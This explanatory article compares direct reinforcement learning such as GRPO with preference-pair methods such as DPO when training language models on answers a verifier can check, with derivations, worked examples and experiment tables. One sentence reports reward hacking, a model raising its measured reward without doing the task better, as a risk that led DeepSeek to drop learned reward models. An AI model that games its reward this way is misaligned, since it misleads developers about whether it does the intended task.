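# Direct Reinforcement Learning or Preference Pairs When Answers Can Be Checked

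## What are the two ways to train a model on answers that can be checked?

A language model first learns from a very large body of text and then goes through post-training, a shorter stage that makes some answers more likely and others less likely. For some tasks, a program can determine which answers should become more likely. It can compare a math answer with a known result, run code against tests, or check for capital letters when the instruction is to write only in lower case.

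Developers train models on checked answers in two main ways. They can use the result of the check directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earned a high reward. They can also convert the results into comparisons, such as "this answer is better than that one", and then apply a method built for comparisons, most often Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Both ways can start from the same checked answers, so if training on comparisons ever does better, the cause must be either what the conversion does to the signal or some other part of the training that changed along with it.

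### How a verifier scores answers

A verifier is a program that checks an answer and assigns it a number, called the verifiable reward, which is usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes three kinds of check: matching the answer against a reference result, executing code, and testing whether the text obeys a constraint such as a required format. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, checks grade-school word problems by extracting the last number in the model's answer and comparing it with the reference. For instructions, it uses a separate small function to check each type of constraint.

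Even matching answers takes some care. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a tool that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. They also removed proof problems, which answer matching handles badly, and multiple-choice problems, where a guess can be correct. In mathematics the check normally covers only the final result, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number still scores 1.

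Suppose a model receives one problem and writes eight answers to it. The answers can differ because the model picks each next piece of text partly at random. The model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, is called the policy. The verifier accepts two of the eight answers and rejects six, so the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts, is 25%.

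### Using the reward directly

Direct reinforcement learning (direct RL) trains on those eight numbers as they stand. *Tulu 3* named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It took the objective already in use for learning from human feedback and put a verifier where a trained reward model had been:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

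Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) its reward and π the policy. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty.

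*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, treats the penalty as regularisation. Without it, the policy may drift into regions where the reward is a poor guide to quality. The penalty is still needed when a verifier checks the answers. In *Tulu 3*, lowering the penalty's weight, β, moved the models further from their starting point and typically reduced their average score over a wide set of tests.

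The direct RL method in most of the comparisons is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI later used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO samples a group of G answers to one prompt, scores them all, and gives answer i an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

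An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong answers less likely, weighting each answer's update by the size of its advantage. The eight advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5.

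For pass/fail rewards the formula depends only on the pass rate p. Mroueh derives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, and Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, arrive at the same expressions. For groups of eight they give:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
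| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on the policy, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the verifier's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the reward. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer where others give 1, which would make no difference under this formula.

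Lanchantin and colleagues leave out the division, so their version would give the example's answers +0.75 and −0.25. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the baseline that GRPO computes from the group. The standard GRPO objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. It clips this ratio, as PPO does, so that one batch cannot move the policy too far.

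### Turning the reward into pairs

The preference route uses the same eight verdicts to form pairs of answers to one prompt, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lanchantin and colleagues pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, so the other six answers in the example play no part in the update. They also tried a variant called GroupDPO, which uses every possible pairing, or 2 × 6 = 12 pairs in the example. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) falls between the two, with 30 sampled answers and ten pairs per problem. The trainer skips any group with no correct answer or no wrong one, because it yields no pairs. GRPO's advantages vanish in these same groups. Li and colleagues rewrite the GRPO objective as a sum over all correct–wrong pairs, so the two update rules are more alike than they look.

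DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out. The formula suits judges who sometimes disagree. A verifier that applies a fixed rule never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, and the formula can represent that certainty only with an infinitely large gap between the scores.

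Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, get from this formula to a training loss in a few steps. They begin with the KL-penalised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

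where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It would be very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and it drops out of their difference. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and asking for the policy under which the recorded preferences are most probable, yields the DPO loss for a chosen answer y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>r</sub>:

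$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm measures how far the policy has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference model. When training starts from the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls only to about 0.63 with β = 0.1, the value that Pang and colleagues used for word problems. The loss therefore still pushes strongly to widen the gap between the two answers. It does not include the reward. Computing it requires two texts, a label for which is better, and the probability of each text under the policy and the reference model.

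Rafailov and colleagues designed direct preference optimization (DPO) for human judgements. In the standard procedure at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared answers, and researchers fitted a reward model (a model that predicts a quality score) to their choices, then ran reinforcement learning using its scores. DPO removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and was first tested on summaries, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of generated text. Pairs made sense in that setting because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

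That reason for using pairs does not apply to checked answers, because a verifier already supplies a score, but convenience is still a reason to use them. In *Tulu 3*'s experiments on general preference data, a PPO run took roughly 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one. *DeepSeekMath* listed DPO with a rule-based correctness check among its methods in February 2024, and two months later Pang and colleagues built a training procedure around the idea. Over four rounds of sampling, pairing and training, they raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 55.6% to 81.6% on grade-school problems. Plain DPO let the probability of correct answers fall during training as long as the probability of wrong answers fell faster, so they had to add a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of correct answers.

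### A reward model in between

A third route is to train a reward model on pairs that the verifier has labelled, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for code in *ACECODER*. They sampled 16 programs per question and ran each against a set of tests. They kept a pair only if the better program passed more than 80% of its tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program also had to pass at least one test, since a total failure often came from a trivial syntax error or a missing software package. They then trained a reward model on the remaining pairs, about 300,000, with the Bradley–Terry loss. They also ran reinforcement learning directly on the test results, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

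GRPO is now the method most associated with verifiable rewards, but its first experiments also used them indirectly. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model on rule-based judgements of correctness and used GRPO to maximise that model's scores. By the time of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had stopped using a reward model for reasoning tasks, citing the resources needed to retrain one and the risk of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

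### Four choices in one comparison

The names GRPO and DPO usually stand for whole training packages, not just formulas. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) summarises the common ones. Those for mathematics, code and tool use combine numerical rewards with learning from the policy's own current answers, while those for safety and chat combine preferences with either current or older answers. Each package involves at least four separate choices.

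The methods differ in the form of the signal and in the loss, and one can change without the other. The trainer can receive the eight answers as eight rewards or as one or more pairs. If GRPO received only the two answers that DPO would have used, one right and one wrong, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and the two methods would train on the same data with different losses. The third route also separates signal from loss, because it passes the signal through pairs but still trains the policy by reinforcement learning.

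Training runs also differ in how fresh the answers are. Lanchantin and colleagues measure this with s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Offline training samples all the answers before training starts, so s is infinite. Online training samples from the current policy at every step, so s = 1. Anything in between is semi-online, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. DPO began as an offline method and GRPO as an online one, but neither has to be used that way. Pang and colleagues resampled between rounds, which makes their DPO semi-online. *DeepSeek-R1*'s training drew 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had been updated 15 times since it generated the answers.

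The answers in an offline set may come from an earlier copy of the policy, a different and perhaps stronger model, or people. DPO can train on all of these because its loss doesn't depend on where a text came from. Pang and colleagues, for instance, added the human-written solution to the pool of correct answers in case the model had produced no correct ones. GRPO's probability ratio, by contrast, can correct for only a modest mismatch between the policy and the writer of the answers.

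A fair test changes the loss, the freshness of the answers or the source of the score, and keeps the other two fixed. The DPO and GRPO setups listed in *DeepSeekMath* differ in all three. Its DPO uses answers from the initial model and a rule-based check, while its GRPO uses answers from the current policy and a reward model. If one beat the other, any of these differences could be the cause. *DeepSeekMath* also contains a cleaner comparison. It trains a model to imitate correct answers, once using answers from the initial model and once using answers from the current policy, with the same loss and the same check. The run using current-policy answers did clearly better later in training, so freshness alone can produce a gap that a reader might wrongly credit to the loss.

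Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to a fair test of the loss. They use the same starting model, problems and verifier to run DPO at several values of s and GRPO at s = 1. Comparing online DPO with GRPO removes the differences in how fresh the answers are and who wrote them. DPO still learns from only two answers per problem, while GRPO learns from the whole group, so they also run GroupDPO, which uses every correct–wrong pair, to remove that difference.

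## What information is lost when rewards become preferences?

Rewards are cardinal information because they give each answer a number, which shows how far apart two answers are. Converting them into a preference pair keeps only the ordinal information, namely which answer is better. How much information this loses depends on the kind of reward.

### Pass/fail rewards

When the reward is always 1 or 0, the chosen answer in a pair scored 1 and the rejected answer scored 0. Anyone who knows how the verifier scores can recover both rewards from the pair, so the conversion loses no information about those two answers.

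Keeping only one preference pair from a group loses the pass rate. A pair from the earlier example, where two of eight answers were correct, looks just like a pair from a group where seven were. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update depends on how evenly the group splits between correct and incorrect answers, which can't be determined from one pair. A trainer who keeps all twelve pairs, as GroupDPO does, can still recover the pass rate, because the pairs contain two different chosen answers and six different rejected ones.

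### Groups with identical results

Groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, which teach neither GRPO nor DPO anything, are common. For a pass rate p and a group of G answers, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance of such a group as

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per problem, the chance that all are wrong is about 10% at a pass rate of 25%, and 66% at a pass rate of 5%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that got 0.08% of its answers to grade-school problems right under a bare prompt, which would make 99.4% of its groups entirely wrong. A different prompt raised the rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would carry a signal. These calculations treat all problems as equally hard, but real problems vary, which makes groups with identical rewards more common. When Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*,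 trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, the share of answers in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%.

Rewards differ between a group of all correct answers and a group of all wrong ones, but GRPO removes this difference by subtracting each group's mean. A direct RL method that takes its baseline from elsewhere can still learn from these groups. PPO, for example, gets its baseline from a second network. Xu and Ding use a running estimate of each problem's pass rate, which discounts old results faster when the policy has changed more. If the estimate is 25%, eight new answers each get an advantage of −0.25 before rescaling if they all fail, or +0.75 if they all pass.

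On five mathematics competitions, their method averaged 63.8% and GRPO averaged 60.4% when the final answer was a majority vote over 32 attempts. Average accuracy on single attempts was nearly the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. The method also rescales advantages differently and samples some problems more often, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the rescued groups.

Another remedy is to keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists a GRPO variant, DAPO, that resamples this way, and a DPO trainer could do the same. The number of answers needed rises quickly on hard problems. Xu and Ding calculate that its expected value is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is about 10 answers at a pass rate of 10% and 100 at 1%.

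A method called RL-ZVP instead computes advantages for groups with identical rewards from the policy's uncertainty about each token. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added it to a GRPO pipeline for two small models, which raised average scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. This suggests there may be little to recover from these groups, at least when the extra signal comes from something other than the reward.

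Preference-style training can also use groups in which every answer is wrong. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for single answers labelled good or bad. The loss compares the log-ratio used in DPO with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall, and pushes the ratio above that estimate for good answers and below it for bad ones. A group of eight wrong answers therefore supplies eight bad examples, whereas DPO could not form a pair from it.

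Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that KTO did worse than DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. The KTO version beat the starting model in 68.9% of comparisons, compared with 81.7% for the DPO version. Both experiments trained on general preference data, so they don't show how much KTO would gain from identical groups of checked answers.

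### Graded rewards

Some verifiers return a score with more than two possible values. A program's reward might depend on its speed or on the share of tests it passes, and a reward for stated confidence might penalise a confident error more than a hesitant one.

Preference pairs record which answer is better but not by how much. If three correct programs run in 1.0, 1.1 and 10 seconds, "the first beats the second" and "the first beats the third" become identical labels, although one gap is trivial and the other is tenfold. The pairs also don't show how good the answers are overall. If the policy usually writes programs that take 20 seconds, all three are improvements, but DPO still pushes the slower program in each pair down relative to the faster one. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) raise this second objection to learning from relative signals.

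Both routes start from an objective whose best policy weights answers by exp(r/β), so the size of the reward gap matters. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 should multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 2.7. A gap of 0.8 should multiply them by about 3,000, but both gaps produce the same preference label.

Human comparisons can retain some information about the size of the gap between two answers, because people disagree more often about close calls. If the chance of winning depends on the gap, repeated comparisons can reveal its size. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) makes this point when it distinguishes such feedback from purely ordinal feedback. But developers often discard this information. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that many prominent systems reduce annotators'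 judgements to a majority vote. A verifier that applies a fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, so repeating a comparison doesn't reveal the size of the gap.

### A limit on what comparisons can settle

Suppose training can make one of two changes to a model, but not both, and that users send four prompts equally often.

| | Gain on prompt 1 | Gain on each of prompts 2, 3 and 4 | Prompts improved | Average gain |
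|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Change B | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.075 |

B beats A by three wins to one, but A has the higher expected reward. If A's gain on the first prompt were 0.2 instead of 0.8, its average gain would fall to 0.05 and B would be the better change, but the record of wins and losses would stay the same. A procedure that uses only that record must choose the same change in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

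In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons, however many, can select the most preferred model for every possible set of available models and every possible preference over them. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. It compares two sets of preferences that agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both sets produce the same comparison data, but the most preferred model is different for each.

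This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinal training goes wrong. The problem disappears if one available model is best on every prompt, but trade-offs seem to be common. Whitfill and Slocum followed individual examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, even as the overall loss fell.

The paper proves its theorem for human feedback, where a developer has to collect the missing magnitudes separately. Its solution was to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. The theorem applies equally to a graded verifier, but in that case the developer already has the magnitudes and discards them when converting rewards to preferences.

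With a single pass/fail reward, the theorem hardly matters. A gain of 0.8 on a prompt now has to mean a rise in the pass rate, say from 10% to 90%. Draw one answer from the new policy and one from the old. The new policy's answer wins 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and loses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, a net lead of 80 points. A rise from 50% to 60% gives 30% wins and 20% losses, a net lead of 10. In general, for an old pass rate p and a new one q,

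$$q(1-p)-p(1-q)=q-p$$

so wins minus losses equals the gain in expected reward. In the table, this count would give A 80 points and B 30, and would pick the right change.

The word "hardly" is needed because the calculation counts ties as comparisons with no winner, whereas DPO's pairs leave them out. Without ties, raising the pass rate from 1% to 2% produces the same share of wins, 67%, as raising it from 50% to 67%. A developer may also care more about some problems than others, but neither preference pairs nor pass/fail rewards record this, so direct RL would do no better unless someone weighted the problems.

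Whitfill and Slocum also ran an experiment that resembles the verifier's case. They scored pairs of answers with an existing reward model, then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the score differences and another, using DPO, on only the sign of each difference. Training on the differences gave a 50% higher mean reward. This result is suggestive at best for mathematics or code, because the two runs used different losses as well as different signals, and the scores came from a reward model instead of a check.

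### Losses that keep the magnitudes

DPO's derivation works with the rewards themselves until its last step, which puts their difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, stop one step earlier and fit the reward difference directly:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

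Here the reference model is the policy from the start of the current round. The loss takes the same inputs as DPO, plus the two rewards that the verifier has already computed. The DPO form therefore doesn't require discarding the reward magnitudes.

REBEL sets a target for the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. The target grows with the reward difference, and the loss pulls the policy back if the gap overshoots it. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens. When two answers have equal rewards, REBEL's target is zero. A tied pair therefore produces no gradient at the start of a round, when both log-ratios are zero, but later it discourages the policy from separating the two answers.

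Gao and colleagues tested REBEL mainly on summaries, chat and images. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, tested it on competition mathematics with pass/fail rewards, training models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. REBEL scored higher than GRPO in eight of twelve comparisons, including all four with the largest model, which scored 74.6% with REBEL and 73.2% with GRPO on the main test. Both methods trained on fresh answers with the same reward, but GRPO received only two answers per problem, far fewer than usual. Every reward gap was 0 or 1, so the experiment shows that REBEL's squared loss can compete with GRPO with pass/fail rewards, but not whether using the size of the reward gap helps.

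Sun and colleagues develop reward-aware preference optimization into a general framework. It also trains the policy to match a target gap, with a choice of how to measure the mismatch. One version keeps DPO's logistic form but replaces its target probability of 1 with the Bradley–Terry probability for the scaled gap. DPO is the special case in which every gap is infinite, and IPO sets every gap to the same fixed number. With pass/fail rewards, every pair of one passing and one failing answer has the same gap, so the framework only softens DPO's target by a constant amount.

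Sun and colleagues report no results on mathematics or code. They scored chat answers with a reward model whose scores they treated as ground truth, and using the size of the reward gap didn't help here. With two answers per prompt, sampled before training, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat the starting model 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the gap-matching logistic version. At 70 billion parameters, the figures were 81.7% and 78.7%. The squared version did worse at both sizes. Switching the logistic version from answers sampled before training to fresh ones, with four per prompt, made a larger difference. Its win rate rose from 70.2% to 78.6% on the smaller model and from 77.1% to 85.7% on the larger one.

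Matrenok and colleagues drop the pair altogether. Their method, QRPO, needs no second answer to cancel the rescaling constant Z(x), because it makes the constant computable by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If rewards take many values, these quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, which gives

$$Z=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

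The trainer can then fit each answer's log-ratio to its own target, and two good answers can both become more likely.

They tested it on LeetCode programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward:

| Training method | Signal in the loss | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 20.9% |
| SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model | which answer is better | 22.3% |
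| REBEL | difference between the two rewards | 26.1% |
| DPO | which answer is better | 30.2% |
| QRPO | quantile of a single answer | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues take QRPO's lead as evidence that converting rewards to preferences loses a useful signal, but the table only partly supports this. REBEL is the one method here that uses the raw size of the reward gap, and it finished four points behind DPO. QRPO's quantile is a kind of rank, so a program that beats 90% of the reference answers gets 0.9 whether it beats them narrowly or by a wide margin. QRPO still records where an answer stands among the model's usual attempts, which a preference pair does not. That information may be more useful than the exact gap, though QRPO's lead over DPO is only 2.5 points, with uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4.

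For pass/fail rewards, the rescaling constant is even easier to estimate, because it depends only on β and the reference model's pass rate. Brantley and colleagues use this in their method, A*-PO. Before training, they sample eight answers per problem from the reference model and compute a baseline. During training, they draw one new answer at a time and fit its log-ratio, scaled by a separate β, to its reward minus that baseline. With their settings, if the reference model solves a problem two times in eight, the target is +0.52 for a correct answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. If it solves the problem only once in eight, the targets are +0.71 and −0.29, so the loss again depends on the pass rate. If all eight attempts fail, the target is +1 for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. On the main mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with A*-PO scored 76.2%, ahead of both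 REBEL and two-answer GRPO, but at the two smaller sizes the three methods were within about a point of one another.

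## How different are the two update rules?

When GRPO and DPO train on the same fresh answers, their first updates point in the same direction. They differ in how much weight each problem gets, how that weight changes during training, and where training would end up if it ran forever.

### One GRPO update

Suppose the policy generates G answers to a problem, m correct and n wrong. Each answer has a score vector v, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Moving the parameters slightly along v makes that answer more likely. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO multiplies each answer's score vector by its advantage and moves the parameters along the average of these products.

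With pass/fail rewards and a pass rate of m/G, the advantage formula gives √(n/m) for a correct answer and −√(m/n) for a wrong one. If v̄<sub>c</sub> and v̄<sub>w</sub> are the mean score vectors of the correct and wrong answers, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(m\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;\bar v_c-n\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\bar v_w\right)=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar v_c-\bar v_w\big)$$

The bracket on the right gives the direction, away from the wrong answers and towards the correct ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which GRPO divides by when it computes advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that this holds for any group size and any number of model parameters.

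Mroueh describes GRPO as a weighted contrastive loss, which raises the probability of one set of examples and lowers that of another. The policy generates both sets, and the weights change with its pass rate. Clipping removes an answer's contribution to the update once its probability has moved a set fraction in the intended direction.

### One DPO update

The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(u), where u is β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Its derivative with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u, which is β(v<sub>c</sub> − v<sub>r</sub>) for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r. Moving downhill on the loss gives the update

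$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(v_c-v_r\big)$$

For a group of one correct and one wrong answer, GRPO's update is ½(v<sub>c</sub> − v<sub>r</sub>). DPO's update has the same direction, but its weight is βσ(−u) instead of ½.

When training starts from the reference model, u is 0 and DPO's weight is β/2. The weight shrinks as the policy comes to favour the right answer, and grows towards β if it comes to favour the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this changing weight could make the model degenerate.

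The weight shrinks slowly, however. With β = 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its starting value only when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 29, meaning the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one have grown by a factor of about six trillion. If both answers are 1,000 tokens long, each token's probability has to change by only about 1.5% on average, rising in the correct answer and falling in the wrong one.

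GRPO's weight depends on how the latest group of answers splits between right and wrong, not on how far the policy has moved from a reference model. The weight therefore falls when the policy gets nearly all its answers right.

The match extends to larger groups. If the trainer forms all mn pairs and averages their DPO updates, the first update is (β/2)(v̄<sub>c</sub> − v̄<sub>w</sub>), which has exactly the same direction as GRPO's. A single random pair gives the same direction on average, but with more noise. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites this shared direction as a reason to train tool-using agents with a preference loss that needs less compute than GRPO.

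After the first update, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, so the two update directions diverge. Standard GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, while DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Even at the first update, the directions match exactly only if the answers are equally long or the trainer omits that division.

### How much weight each problem gets

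A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by length and also the division by the standard deviation. Without the latter, the advantages are n/G and −m/G, and the factor in front of the update becomes mn/G², the square of GRPO's. The table compares the factors for groups of eight:

| Update rule | 1 correct in 8 | 2 correct in 8 | 4 correct in 8 | What the update increases, for large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
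| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | p |
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2 arcsin √p |
| DPO, first update | β/2 | β/2 | β/2 | (β/2) log(p/(1 − p)) |

The last column follows from a short calculation. The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the score vectors of its own answers average to zero: p v̄<sub>c</sub> + (1 − p) v̄<sub>w</sub> = 0. The gradient of the pass rate, ∇p, is p v̄<sub>c</sub>. Together these give

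$$\bar v_c-\bar v_w=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Multiplying by the large-group factor p(1 − p) leaves ∇p, so GRPO without the division raises the average pass rate. With the division, the factor is √(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds an objective close to arcsin √p for GRPO, and the plain pass rate for REINFORCE, the oldest version of policy-gradient training. DPO's first update has the constant factor β/2, which gives the gradient of the log-odds of success, so it gives more weight than GRPO to an improvement on a very hard or very easy problem.

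Changing the learning rate can offset a difference in overall scale, so the ratios within each row matter more than the sizes. A group with one success in eight gets 44% of an evenly split group's weight without the division, 66% with it, and 100% under DPO. Groups with no success contribute nothing under any of the rules, which narrows the differences. On average, a problem with a 5% pass rate gets 19% of the weight of a problem with a 50% pass rate without the division, 25% with it, and 34% under DPO.

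The division has a modest effect on real problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* took its starting difficulties from a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems and simulated training with groups of eight. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it.

In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But GRPO's steps are also larger on every mixed group, which may explain part of the difference. Each simulated problem had its own one-parameter policy, so, unlike in a language model, learning on one problem could not help or harm performance on another.

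### GRPO with two answers

A group of one correct and one wrong answer carries the same information as a preference pair. Training GRPO on groups of two therefore tests what is lost by seeing only pairs, without changing the loss function or how recently the answers were generated. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of two with groups of sixteen.

They trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of other problems, with 32 attempts at each. Both versions went through the training problems ten times. To keep 512 answers in every batch, the two-answer version used 256 problems at a time where the other used 32, with a learning rate eight times as high. The table averages single-attempt accuracy over the five tests:

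| Model and training problems | Before training | Two answers | Sixteen answers | Training hours, two and sixteen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, part of DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
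| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, part of DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

The two-answer version generated 150,000 answers, an eighth of the sixteen-answer version's 1.2 million, and took between 16% and 26% of the time. Wu and colleagues call the two versions comparable, which is slightly generous, since the sixteen-answer version scored higher in 19 of the 25 comparisons and averaged about one point higher across all 25. Still, that difference is small given how many fewer answers the two-answer version generated.

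Changing the group size in the experiment also changed the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of two with one right and one wrong answer, the rewards lie ½ above and ½ below their mean and the standard deviation is also ½, so the division only doubles every advantage. Two-answer GRPO is therefore GRPO without the division, and it raises the plain pass rate. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues removed this difference by dropping the division at every group size. Groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 then followed similar learning curves, and training reward rose with the total number of answers generated.

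Groups of two are most likely to fall short on hard problems. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of two contains both a success and a failure only 9.5% of the time, compared with 56% for a group of sixteen. Wu and colleagues argue that the total number of answers matters more than how the trainer groups them. Eight groups of two have a 55% chance of including at least one mixed group, almost the same as one group of sixteen. If the policy improves between groups, its chance of finding a correct answer rises.

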